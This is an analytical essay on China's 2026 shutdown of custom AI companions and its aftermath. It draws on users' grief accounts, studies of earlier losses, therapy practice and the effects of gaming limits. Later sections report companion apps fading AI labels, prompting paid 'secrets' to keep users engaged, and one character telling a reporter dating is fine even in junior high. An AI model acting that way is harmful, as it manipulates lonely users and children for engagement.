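### What Chinese users told reporters

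Yan Yongqi, 19, had exchanged 280,000 messages with her Doubao boyfriend. Before 15 July, while the companion still worked, she said, "I really felt like I couldn't go on living," and that she did nothing at home but cry, according to the report that The Star carried. To her, the notice was like hearing the date of her lover's death and being unable to prevent it. The 19-year-old student in TechRadar's July article is probably the same person.

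A 24-year-old postgraduate in Kunming, surnamed Li, lost an agent based on Scaramouche, a character from the video game Genshin Impact. She had started talking to him two years earlier, as a stressed college student, and soon did so for more than five hours a day. She told Sixth Tone that he had pulled her out of a spiral of self-doubt. She could understand the commercial and regulatory reasons for the shutdown, but thought its bluntness disregarded what users had invested. On their last day, she and Scaramouche recalled watching fireworks and cooking together. She promised to find him again, and felt hollow afterwards.

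The Associated Press interviewed a Li Linlin, also 24, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days after losing him. She may be the same woman as the Li in Kunming. The main discrepancy is that the Li in Kunming had a last day with Scaramouche, while *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (Fu, 2026) reports that Li Linlin never got to say goodbye. Counting them as one case is safer.

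Yang Shuming (a pseudonym) had her companion for the shortest time. Her boyfriend died in a car accident at the end of June. Hoping it would help her through her grief, she cloned his voice and gave an agent his personality, family history, hobbies and their memories together. Its replies were rather formulaic, but she told 中国新闻周刊 that they were enough for her. Four days after she finished it, and within about two weeks of the accident, she learned that Doubao was closing the feature, and felt she had lost him again. A therapist might reasonably have worried that the copy would make it harder for her to accept his death, but she had it too briefly for anyone to know whether it would.

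For some users the loss began earlier. Wu Han, another pseudonymous user, had confided in a "gentle older sister" since October 2024. In April 2026 the agent became colder. When Wu asked for a hug, it replied that she was too young for such things. She suspected that the company had already begun adjusting the product. Yang's *‘Cyber heartbreak’ wave sweeps China social media* describes users writing eulogies for AI partners after updates and server closures, which became known on Chinese social media as "cyber widowhood".

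These accounts are good evidence that some people suffered badly, but they can't show how many. Reporters look for people who are posting about their loss, so they are unlikely to include someone who didn't mind and went back to using Doubao for homework. Reactions varied even among the people in the articles. Wang, the student in Hebei, said she was bored and missed her agent. Tang, a user in Tianjin, was "shocked and helpless", but she had mainly used her agents to develop stories about her own characters. None of these articles reports a death linked to the shutdown, but that is only weakly reassuring, because a family might not know about the companion or might not tell a journalist.

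### Grief that other people don't accept

Psychologists use the term disenfranchised grief for mourning that other people do not accept as legitimate, which can include grief for a pet or a secret lover. Someone who loses a chatbot may tell no one because they expect to be laughed at. They then have to cope without the support a widow can usually expect, such as a funeral, time off work and visits from friends, and may also feel ashamed of being upset.

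Jaime Banks, who studies relationships between people and machines, told Syracuse University's School of Information Studies that users may go through "deep grief with no support" if other people don't recognise the loss of an AI companion. This is a particular risk for people who confided in an AI because nobody else would listen. Cheng Lu burst into tears when Doubao's notice appeared on her screen, but her confidants had found her melodramatic, so she would have had good reason not to tell them why.

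Chen Yu, the doctoral student at Fudan University who studies AI companionship, thinks users can recover only when others acknowledge their distress. This is probably too strong, since people do get over private losses, and she cites no measurements of recovery. But she also made the most concrete proposal in the Chinese coverage, telling Sixth Tone that a platform that must close its agents should give users ways to mourn, save their memories and move their characters elsewhere. She believes users most want to keep a relationship and the sense that someone remembers them.

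The companies met part of this proposal by letting users export their chats and, in ByteDance's case, inviting them to Maoxiang. Neither company seems to have offered users a way to mourn, although a farewell message from the character would presumably have cost little.

Chen's suggestions could also work against each other, because a saved chat is a keepsake from a relationship that has ended, while moving a character is an attempt to keep the relationship going. *"Death" of a Chatbot*, a 2026 paper by Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab, examined posts from five Reddit forums about AI companions. The researchers used a language model to pick out 86,551 posts that might concern the end of a relationship with an AI, then analysed about 800 themselves. People who thought the loss was final tended to look back on it and move on, while those who thought they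 could reverse it often kept trying to repair or rebuild the companion. One of them fed old conversations and letters into new chatbots, watched each copy fail, and wrote of being unable to stop "this cyclical sequence of pain".

Psychologists call this second situation ambiguous loss, where someone is neither fully present nor fully gone. It may describe Li's position fairly well, since she told Scaramouche that it was not the end. However, the study can't show that false hope prolongs grief, because the most attached people might both hope and grieve for longer. The researchers also read posts as people wrote them and did not follow the writers to see who recovered.

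### Replika and Soulmate in 2023

The best-documented earlier loss came after a regulator intervened, as in China. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, partly because minors could reach sexual content. The company removed erotic role-play for users everywhere without warning them. The companions still talked to users but responded to advances with "let's change the subject".

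*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) draws on all 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Posts per day rose fourfold after the update. The share that software classed as negative rose from about 25 to 38 per cent, with no such rise over the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update. Posts containing terms linked to poor mental health rose from 4 (0.13 per cent of posts) before the update to 63 (0.65 per cent) after it.

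Despite the fivefold increase, more than 99 per cent of posts still contained no such terms. The software also made mistakes. When the researchers read 100 posts that it had classed as sad, 65 clearly expressed sadness, and 40 linked it to having lost their Replika altogether, even though the app was still running. Replika's users kept their companions in an altered form. Doubao's users lost theirs completely, which could make the effect worse, but they had some warning, which could soften it.

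To test cause and effect, the researchers asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Some read that their companion had turned cold and rejected them, and others that it was unchanged. They rated how much they would mourn the original companion and feel that life had less meaning, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 50.6 for a cold companion and 8.5 for an unchanged one. If the company let users go back to the old version, the average for a cold companion fell to 39.0. Being able to go back therefore seems to reduce the distress but not remove it. However, the users only imagined the loss, and people may be poor at predicting how they would feel.

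Soulmate, another companion app, closed completely in September 2023, with between a few days' and a week's warning. Banks obtained ethics approval within about 24 hours and collected written answers from roughly 60 users around the time of the closure. According to the summary in *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), most experienced the loss as a complicated emotional and technological event. They often described it as a metaphorical or literal death and tried to recreate their companion on another platform. A few were merely disappointed.

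Banks's participants knew they were talking to software. In Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*, she paraphrased their attitude as "even if it's not real, my feelings about the connection are". This is evidence that people can grieve for a chatbot without being fooled by it, and it casts some doubt on how well the Measures' reminders that a companion is an AI could protect users from grief. But Banks recruited through a forum for Soulmate users, so she probably heard from the people who cared most, and she had no measurements from before they learned of the closure.

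### Two withdrawals of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was a general model inside ChatGPT, so it resembles Doubao more closely than a dedicated companion app does. OpenAI replaced it in August 2025, then brought it back for paying users after an outcry. It withdrew the model again in February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice, so some users lost it twice.

*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a comparison of Japanese and English comments about the first withdrawal, quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning and asked to be allowed to choose the old model again. Other commenters complained that the new model reasoned badly or contradicted itself. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied the campaign to keep GPT-4o and found both attachment to it as a companion and reliance on it as a tool. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the backlash as grief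 at losing an attachment rather than a rational judgement about what the new model could do. The comments fit a mixture of the two better, and the same person can grieve for the old model and also think the new one is less capable.

These studies show what people said in public during a campaign, when dramatic language might help persuade OpenAI to reverse its decision, as it did once in 2025. Chinese users had a similar incentive in July, and some urged others to call the authorities and the companies. This is another reason not to estimate typical distress from the most moving posts, though it does not make the users' grief insincere.

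### Comparing nineteen losses

Do and colleagues made the broadest attempt to measure the effect of such losses. They listed 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company closed or changed an AI companion, and could analyse 19 of them using Reddit. For each of the 19, they collected every post and comment in the relevant forums from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it, about 7.1 million in total. They used software trained on mental health forums to estimate how many expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts. They then compared the trend before and after each change, using forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for other events at the time.

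In an average case, the odds of a post expressing anxiety rose by 10 per cent, stress by 6 per cent and suicidal thoughts by 11.5 per cent. These are relative increases, so if 1 per cent of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 1.1 per cent would do so afterwards. The estimate for suicidal thoughts was uncertain enough that the true change could have been a slight fall. Software that learns from patterns of words could also misread some posts, since people often describe a lost companion as dead or killed.

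Loneliness did not clearly rise on average, but the effect depended on what the company took away. When users lost the companion or something central to the relationship, the immediate change in the odds of a lonely post was 35 per cent worse than when the relationship could continue much as before. The difference for suicidal thoughts was 46 per cent. When the company gave no practical help, such as exported chats or temporary access to the old version, the effect on loneliness was 49 per cent worse than when it gave some.

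The July shutdown happened too late to be included in the study. By the study's criteria, the companies would do badly on the first, because users lost the companion, but better on the second, because they could export their conversations. If the pattern holds in China, Doubao's archive may have spared some users a few weeks of added loneliness. But the study compared only 19 cases, so a few unusual ones could account for these differences. The researchers also had to rate each company's help as either present or absent, so a saved chat counted the same as access to the old model.

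### How long the distress lasted

Nobody has good figures on how long this kind of grief lasts. In the Replika study, negative posts were still unusually common when the data ended on 28 February, less than four weeks after the change. Even if the data had covered a longer period, the natural course of users' grief would have been hard to follow, because Replika gave long-standing users their old companions back on 24 March.

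Do and colleagues stopped measuring after 14 days. Until then, the extra loneliness in cases without practical help faded by nearly 4 per cent a day. At that rate it would have disappeared after ten or eleven days, though both figures are very uncertain. People may have recovered quickly, but it is equally possible that the loneliest stopped visiting a forum about a companion they no longer had. In *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Using Large Language Model-based Conversational Agents* (2023), Replika users described "post-update blues" that lasted from a few hours to a couple of months.

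In Fu's article, published almost four weeks after the Chinese shutdown, Li Linlin said she still missed her companion. Missing someone after a month is normal in any bereavement, and it is weak evidence of whether a person can work, sleep or see friends.

None of these studies gave users a loneliness questionnaire both before and after a real closure. De Freitas and colleagues included "I feel alone" among the mental health terms they counted, but they did not report loneliness separately. Do and colleagues came closest by measuring how lonely a forum sounded. So there is reasonable evidence that sudden loss causes acute distress in some attached users, but very little on whether it leaves them lonelier a few months later. Sutton's prediction that removal will leave lonely people worse off concerns that longer period, and researchers have not tested it.

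### Twelve days' notice and the end of therapy

Clinicians have more experience of ending relationships that people depend on, and Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026) apply that experience to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*. Kelly and Moore are psychologists in the psychiatry department of a US medical school, where their co-authors also work. The group proposes the term "AI discontinuation effects" for the distress, grief or anxiety that may follow when an AI mental health service suddenly ends or gets much worse. Companions are not their main subject, but they cite Replika and note that many people already use general chatbots for support.

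They compare such an ending with the last phase of therapy, when therapist and client usually review what has changed, rehearse how the client will manage alone and plan for setbacks. In one study they cite, clients who had agreed with their counsellor to finish felt prepared, while those whose counsellor ended the therapy were more often disappointed and worried. Under the American Psychological Association's ethics code, psychologists should stop therapy that is harming a client. Before it ends, they should offer counselling about the ending and suggest other providers, unless the client's or insurer's actions make that impossible. A therapist who thinks AI companions are harmful could therefore want them to end and still object to how the companies ended them.

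Their recommendations go well beyond a notice:

- Tell users at the start that the service may end, then give a minimum period of notice with repeated reminders.
- Reduce contact gradually where possible, ideally at a pace the user controls, while teaching skills that replace it.
- Let users keep their conversations and a summary of what helped them.
- Explain the reason for closing and provide a proper farewell.
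- Identify people at high risk, such as those with suicidal thoughts, and give them more time and a route to human help.

The authors also suggest that keeping some form of access may be better than even the best-planned ending.

This advice is sensible, but it rests mostly on analogy. The article is a viewpoint with no new data, and it says its model still needs validating. It cites a trial of Woebot, an older therapy chatbot, as noting that depression returned in some users after it stopped, but doesn't say how many. The article acknowledges that returning symptoms could reflect an ordinary relapse or a treatment whose benefits never lasted. It also acknowledges that a chatbot's closure differs from the end of therapy, which therapist and client can negotiate. A custom agent had no course of treatment to complete, so there was no obvious point when its user would have been ready to stop.

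The Chinese companies met some of the easier parts of this standard by announcing a date and letting people save their chats. But Doubao users had twelve days' notice and Qwen users with a companion had six, whereas Kelly and colleagues want services to help people plan during the final "weeks and months". None of the press accounts mentions a gradual reduction, extra help for the heaviest users or a referral to a counsellor. To reach zero by the deadline, someone who talked to an agent for five hours a day would have had to cut a further 25 minutes each day on Doubao or 50 on Qwen, which is closer to stopping abruptly than to tapering.

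It is not certain that more time would have helped. In an experiment that Do and colleagues describe, warning people before an immersive AI interaction ended reduced their feelings of loss, especially if they were strongly attached. But across their own 19 cases, the initial rise in distress was no smaller when companies had given proper warning, although depression afterwards grew by about 1.4 per cent more a day when they had not. Soulmate's users had time to say goodbye, and many still grieved deeply. Yan was in despair during the notice period, so six months' notice might have been worse for her than twelve days, unless someone had helped her use the time.

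Dependence can also be treated by stopping all at once, as many smokers do on a date they choose. No one seems to have compared this with gradual reduction for AI companions. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) points out that there are few established expectations for how a company should wind down an AI companion.

### Whether distress proves dependence

Supporters of limits can argue that the distress in all these accounts shows why the regulator was right to act, because a student who can't face living without a chatbot was dangerously dependent on it. Lumi Yu, a 21-year-old student, seemed to partly agree. She told The Star that "the withdrawal process is just too painful" and that she would not invest her feelings in an AI tool again.

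Talking to an AI companion for five hours a day and being unable to imagine life without it are both signs that a therapist would want to ask about. Kelly and colleagues note that people with gaming disorder can become irritable and anxious when they stop playing, and that users may react similarly to losing an AI. Grief also doesn't show that a relationship was good for someone, since people grieve after leaving partners who treated them badly. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a married father who deleted an AI companion because it was taking up too much of his life. He felt empty and broken afterward, but he may well have been right to delete it.

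But distress at an absence doesn't prove unhealthy dependence, since bereaved people feel it too. Kelly and colleagues separate three things that are often called dependence. Grief is the pain of losing something a person was attached to. Dependency is needing something to cope from day to day. Addiction-like use involves preoccupation, loss of control and distress at cutting down, although researchers still dispute whether addiction to AI exists. The same person can have all three, and Yan's few quoted sentences aren't enough to tell which she had.

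A therapist would look for evidence from before the shutdown, such as whether the person was missing classes, losing sleep or hiding how much they used the companion. The therapist would also want to know what relieved the distress. Someone who mainly craved the habit might settle for any agreeable chatbot. Li built similar agents elsewhere and none of them satisfied her, which looks more like grief for a particular companion.

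Even if the most distressed users were all dependent, that would be a poor defence of a twelve-day shutdown, because heavily dependent users are the ones a sudden removal is most likely to hurt. Dependence is a better reason to prevent new attachments. Doubao could have stopped people creating agents in July and let adults who already had one reduce their use over several months. The Measures' rules on adult companions did not rule this out in principle, though the company would have had to keep paying for safety checks.

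## Whether restrictions bring people back to human company

Wang Jiang of the China Cyberspace Research Institute warned that AI companions draw users away from their social circles. For a restriction to reverse this, users would have to spend less time with AI and more time with other people. There is some evidence from China on the first change but almost none on the second. No survey published between August and early December 2026 appears to have measured loneliness, or time with friends, among people who lost an AI companion in July.

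### Where users went after the shutdown

Many users looked for another AI. Two days after Doubao closed its agents, 北京日报's *“AI陪伴”新规下监管如何真正落地* (2026) described people on social media comparing new apps, asking how to carry over a character's personality and discussing how to get around the new platforms' limits. The apps they mentioned most were Maoxiang, Xingye, Zhumengdao and 芋泥Neko, which all specialise in companions. Several companies bought advertisements to attract these users.

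The new apps disappointed some of these users. 经济观察报 reported that ByteDance let people move some of their data to Maoxiang, but not the memory of past conversations. One user who tried Maoxiang before the shutdown disliked the interface and the advertisements, and found it less immersive. After 15 to 20 minutes, the user's "energy" ran out. The options were to wait, watch an advertisement or subscribe for 25 yuan a month, and the user gave up. This limits use far more strictly than the reminder the Measures require every two hours, although its purpose is presumably to sell subscriptions.

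There seem to be no public download figures for Maoxiang or Xingye for the weeks after the shutdown. The best substitute is 虎嗅网's *字节最没存在感APP，年轻人抢着充钱* (2026), an October article on Maoxiang's business that does not discuss the shutdown. It says the app has had between one and two million monthly users for most of its existence, and that the number has been roughly stable over the past year. The Next Web's figure for June was about twice as high, so the analytics firms clearly count differently.

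Even so, a large migration should have been visible. If 1 per cent of Doubao's monthly users had moved to Maoxiang, it would have gained more than three million users and at least doubled in size. Either far fewer people moved and stayed, or about as many other users left. Those who didn't move to Maoxiang didn't necessarily go back to their friends. Some would have chosen Xingye or a smaller app, and others may never have been very attached. The founder of a companion app that closed in 2025, whose users were mainly outside China, told 经济观察报 that most users have no deep bond with their characters, and that many open several of them each day without typing anything.

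Figures for the general apps are even harder to interpret. 杜 and 罗 (2026), in *AI App月报*, report that Doubao's monthly users rose by 0.17 per cent in July while Qwen's fell by 14.55 per cent. The loss of Qwen's agents may not explain its fall, because DeepSeek, which had never let users build custom characters, lost 15.9 per cent in the same month. The July count would also include anyone who opened Qwen on 2 July and deleted it on the 15th.

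김 (2026), in *중 AI 앱 시장, 월간 사용자 5.77억명…동반·교육형 AI가 뜬다*, cites figures from another firm, Analysys, in which Qwen rose to second place among Chinese AI apps in July, whereas 杜 and 罗 have it slipping to third. Analysys also found that people spent longer on companion services than on any other kind of AI app. In its July data, quoted by 虎嗅网, the average Maoxiang user spent 14.8 minutes a day in the app, compared with 11.6 minutes for Doubao. People evidently kept using companions after the shutdown, but these figures don't show what happened to those who had lost one.

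Many people also confide in ordinary chatbots. People's Daily Online's *Young Chinese workers are turning to AI for emotional support* (2026), published in late September, reports that a growing number of young professionals do so, and that psychologists warn it could weaken their ability to form real relationships. One of these workers, a teacher in Urumqi, had discussed a possible job change with AI because talking to colleagues was awkward and friends might not fully understand. The shutdown barely affected this kind of use.

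### A companion to rebuild and a hobby to find

Evangeline Qi, 24, had talked to her AI boyfriend for nearly two years. As the closure approached, she and a friend who was good with technology began extracting his memories to copy him to another platform. She told Bloomberg, whose article The Star republished, that it was like a long-distance relationship, and that she wouldn't leave him just because he had forgotten a few things. Bloomberg interviewed her before the shutdown, so it is unclear whether she succeeded.

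Lumi Yu, the 21-year-old student who found withdrawal too painful to repeat, planned to take up hobbies in real life. She comes closest to what the regulator hoped for, but she didn't say that her companion had kept her from people. She wanted the hobbies to distract her, and she no longer trusted AI tools because regulators or companies could take them away at any time. A hobby like badminton can lead to friendships more easily than embroidery at home. Yu had not started yet, and nobody seems to have reported how it went.

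Of the two, only Qi was working on something with a friend. This small detail is a reason not to equate giving up an AI with returning to people.

The press has probably missed some people who returned to human company, because a student who closed Doubao and went to dinner with her roommates had no reason to post about it. But the users whom reporters followed after the shutdown, such as Chen with her second AI copy of an ex-boyfriend, mostly describe finding a replacement or having nothing to fill the gap.

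Zhao Jie, a 27-year-old administrator in Beijing, is a clearer case of someone returning to human help, though no shutdown was involved. According to China Daily's *Boundaries set for AI companionship* (2026), she became so attached to a chatbot that she felt anxious whenever she couldn't reach it. When her boyfriend stopped answering her messages after an argument, she sent the whole exchange to the chatbot. She eventually decided she needed professional help and went back to counselling. Nothing in the article suggests that the Measures influenced her. She also already had a counsellor to return to, unlike many of the people in this dispute.

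### What happened when China limited gaming

China's restrictions on video games for minors are the closest precedent that researchers have measured. From late 2019, the government allowed under-18s to play online for an hour and a half on most days and three hours on public holidays. In September 2021, it cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

Zendle and colleagues (2023) tested China's 2019 playtime limits in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*. They used a games industry company's records of about seven billion hours of play to compare how often accounts played heavily before and after the rules. Afterwards, an account was 1.14 times as likely to play heavily in a given week. The researchers had decided in advance to treat anything less than a doubling as too small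 to matter, so they did not conclude that the limits had backfired. They found no credible evidence that heavy play had fallen, and a further analysis covering the 2021 limits did not change that.

The main weakness is that the records did not contain players' ages. The data included adults, whom the rules did not restrict, and their inclusion could have hidden a real fall among children.

Industry figures suggest that minors in China spent less time gaming after the government limited their play in 2021. In its results for the third quarter of that year, Tencent reported that minors accounted for 0.7 per cent of the time people spent on its games in China in September, down from 6.4 per cent a year earlier. In November 2022 an industry body, the China Game Industry Group Committee, reported that more than three-quarters of young players were playing for less than three hours a week. Both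 organisations had good reason to show the government that the limits were working. Tencent also had to rely on the age attached to each account, so a 13-year-old playing on his grandmother's account would have counted as an adult.

The limits therefore probably reduced play on accounts registered to children, but their effect on what children actually did is much less certain. None of these figures shows whether children who played less saw more of their friends or did something else, such as watching videos.

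Gaming limits are also an imperfect comparison for limits on companions. Many children play games with schoolmates, so cutting their gaming time can cut their time with other people, whereas less time with an AI boyfriend takes away no human contact. One game can also replace another fairly well. Li's disappointment with her new agents suggests that a particular companion is harder to replace, so removing it might both reduce use and hurt users more than a gaming limit does.

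The gaming rules also applied only to children, and they limited playing time but left the games running, while the shutdown deleted characters outright. An adult who lost a custom agent could legally open Maoxiang the same evening without using someone else's identity. The precedent is therefore most useful for judging the rules on minors. For adults, it mainly shows that a drop in recorded use of one product is poor evidence that someone's social life has changed.

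### Break reminders and notices that the companion is an AI

The Measures let adults keep their AI companions but interrupt their use with a reminder after every two hours, and with a notice that the content comes from an AI when a user seems too dependent. If these messages worked, they could reduce harm without taking the companion away. No published trial appears to have tested either message on people with long-standing companions.

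Research on gambling gives a rough idea of what a break reminder can do. Auer and Griffiths (2015), in *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up in a real-world setting*, compared two messages that appeared after a player had played 1,000 games in a row. Players stopped in about 0.7 per cent of sessions after a plain message, and in about 1.4 per cent after a fuller one that described how unusual such long play was and addressed common false beliefs about winning. Even with the fuller message, more than 98 per cent of sessions continued. Companion users may respond differently, since they are not chasing losses and may find it rude to leave in the middle of a conversation.

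Most users would never see the two-hour reminder if the average time on Maoxiang is about 15 minutes a day. Someone like Hanjiang, a 30-year-old user, could see it. She told the business publication DT商业观察, in the article that 虎嗅网 republished, that she talked to her Maoxiang characters for several hours on working days and up to ten on days off. In ten unbroken hours she would see five reminders. The rule counts only continuous use, so someone who used the app for 90 minutes before work and another 90 at night would see none.

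Liu Xiaochun, an associate professor at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued in Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) that when users begin to confuse virtual bonds with real relationships, a system should tell them, "This is a machine, not a real person." *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* reports that she also thinks such users should be encouraged to spend more time with people. The notice about AI in the Measures covers only the first half of her proposal. It can correct a mistake about what the companion is, but it doesn't suggest anyone else to talk to.

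Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argued in Trends in Cognitive Sciences in 2026 that people who deliberately seek out a chatbot generally know it isn't human, so reminding them is unlikely to weaken their attachment. For an isolated person whose main source of support is the chatbot, a reminder could make matters worse by emphasising that no person is there. They want researchers to find out when reminders protect people and when companies should withhold them.

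They did not test their argument in an experiment, but some evidence supports parts of it. Banks's Soulmate users knew they were talking to software and still grieved. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, found that replies written by AI made people feel more heard than replies written by humans, but people felt less heard if they believed a reply came from AI. De Freitas and colleagues linked much of a companion's effect on loneliness to feeling heard. A notice might therefore take away some of the comfort without giving the user any more human contact. However, Yin and colleagues studied single replies, and a person who has talked to the same character for a year may pay little attention to another label.

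The timing in the Measures makes this objection more serious, because the users who seem dependent enough to get the notice are likely to include the isolated people Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about. The case for the notice is stronger for users who are confused about what they are talking to, including young children and people with delusions, for whom a blunt message may be worth some discomfort. For a lonely adult who already knows she is talking to software, a suggestion to call someone she has mentioned would at least be aimed at her loneliness, though nobody seems to have tested that either.

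### How the apps applied the rules

Reporters who tried the apps found many reminders and labels hard to notice. 北京日报 tested dozens of characters as the Measures took effect and found the AI label in small greyish-white type that almost disappeared into the background of the characters' pictures. Once a conversation began, nothing else indicated that the user was talking to an AI. Jiang Han, a researcher at the Pangoal Institution, a Chinese think tank, accused some platforms of deliberately weakening the labels to keep their users.

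The newspaper also called many apps' measures against addiction a formality, but it doesn't describe testing whether the reminder appeared after two hours of conversation. It does describe how Xingye prompted its reporter to continue. After the reporter had exchanged more than ten messages with a new character, a notice said the character's files contained new secrets, which cost the equivalent of four yuan to unlock. Users could also pay to see the character's current state or a record of a declaration of love. When the reporter rang Xingye's published number for complaints about harmful content, a recording said the line was out of service.

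Age checks had improved more. 南方都市报's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026) reports that in April and May the newspaper's reporters could skip the youth mode on several companion apps with one tap, and that one character said it was never too early to start dating, even in junior high school. By mid-July, Zhumengdao required adults to verify their identity. EchoMe had disappeared from app stores after the local regulator intervened and had not returned. But the app 喵呜小手机, which had added identity checks, still offered sexualised characters after 15 July, including one whose profile described her as a 16-year-old girl.

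These were spot checks of a few apps within days of the deadline, and companies may have done better since. The regulator announced a campaign against vulgar AI characters on 20 July. Vague rules will still make dependence hard to police. Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told 南方都市报 that the biggest difficulty was that no numerical standard defines when a service is inducing addiction or when a user's distress requires intervention. A company can easily show an inspector an identity check, but it is much harder for either of them to establish that a notice should have appeared on a particular evening.

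For adults who switched apps, the restrictions may at first have had the opposite of their intended effect, because the new apps had faint labels and frequent requests for money. Beibei, who had used Maoxiang for nearly two years, told DT商业观察 that she was unhappy with how the app had changed and had spent almost 1,000 yuan on it in three months, but couldn't bear to leave her favourite characters.

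### Why children may be a separate case

A therapist can consistently oppose taking AI companions away from adults and accept taking them away from children. Li Yuting argues for leaving the choice to clients because they function well and can judge their own lives. A 12-year-old can't usually assess a product designed to keep her talking, and parents and schools already make many decisions for her. Sutton's argument that people turn to AI because community life has collapsed also applies less well to children, since most of them spend their days with others their age, though they may still lack friends.

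Children also have more to lose when an AI companion replaces people, because they may still be learning how to get on with others. Wang Zhechen, a psychology researcher at Fudan University, told Xinhua that children and older adults become attached to AI more easily because it is always available, patient and compliant. The finding that over 20 per cent of surveyed minors wanted to talk only to AI is consistent with this, although it doesn't show whether AI caused that preference. The flirtatious characters that reporters found would be another reason for an age limit even if companions did relieve children's loneliness.

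An Xu, a 15-year-old in Shanghai who used a pseudonym, relied on a Doubao companion to cope with loneliness. They talked by text and voice, and he appeared on her phone as a picture of a boy. Just before the shutdown, she told the technology news site The Information that she saw him as family, "even as a lover", and feared that her feelings would "get much worse" without him (*Crackdown on AI Lovers Ignites Heartbreak in China*, 2026).

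Ruirui, the bullied pupil who had talked to her character for more than 200 days, has a condition affecting her legs. She told 经济观察报 that she had given the character one basic instruction, never to look down on her. When she mentioned her legs, he didn't keep telling her to go to hospital, but described pushing her along on a trip abroad while they watched the sunset. A therapist could reasonably worry that her confidant seldom mentions doctors, but also see that he gives her comfort her classmates had denied her, and ending the conversations would not stop the bullying.

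Unlike the adults who lost companions, An Xu was 15, and no redesign would have made a virtual partner lawful for her. She could still use the plain assistant, or whatever a companion app allows in its minor mode. 南方都市报 found that under-18s on MoMood had to enter a guardian's details and could then choose only English practice or characters offering emotional guidance. Xingye offered them few characters and locked them out from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., according to 北京日报. The curfew protects sleep, but Ruirui mostly turned to her character when she had nobody to talk to or felt low late at night.

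She or An Xu could also try to get around the rules, as children did with games. 北京日报 found minors on social media advising each other to use a parent's identity card. A child who succeeded would get the adult version, with virtual partners and without the minor mode's time limits or guardian controls. Stricter checks, such as face recognition, would stop more children but would require every adult user to give more personal data.

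A therapist could accept the age limit and still object to an abrupt ending. The Measures came out three months before they took effect, which was enough time to stop under-18s from forming new attachments and to prepare those who already had one. A therapist might have wanted someone to ask An Xu in April whom else she could talk to, and to involve a parent or school counsellor if she had nobody. Instead, the twelve days' notice came at about the time Chinese schools close for the summer and pupils see less of their classmates and teachers.
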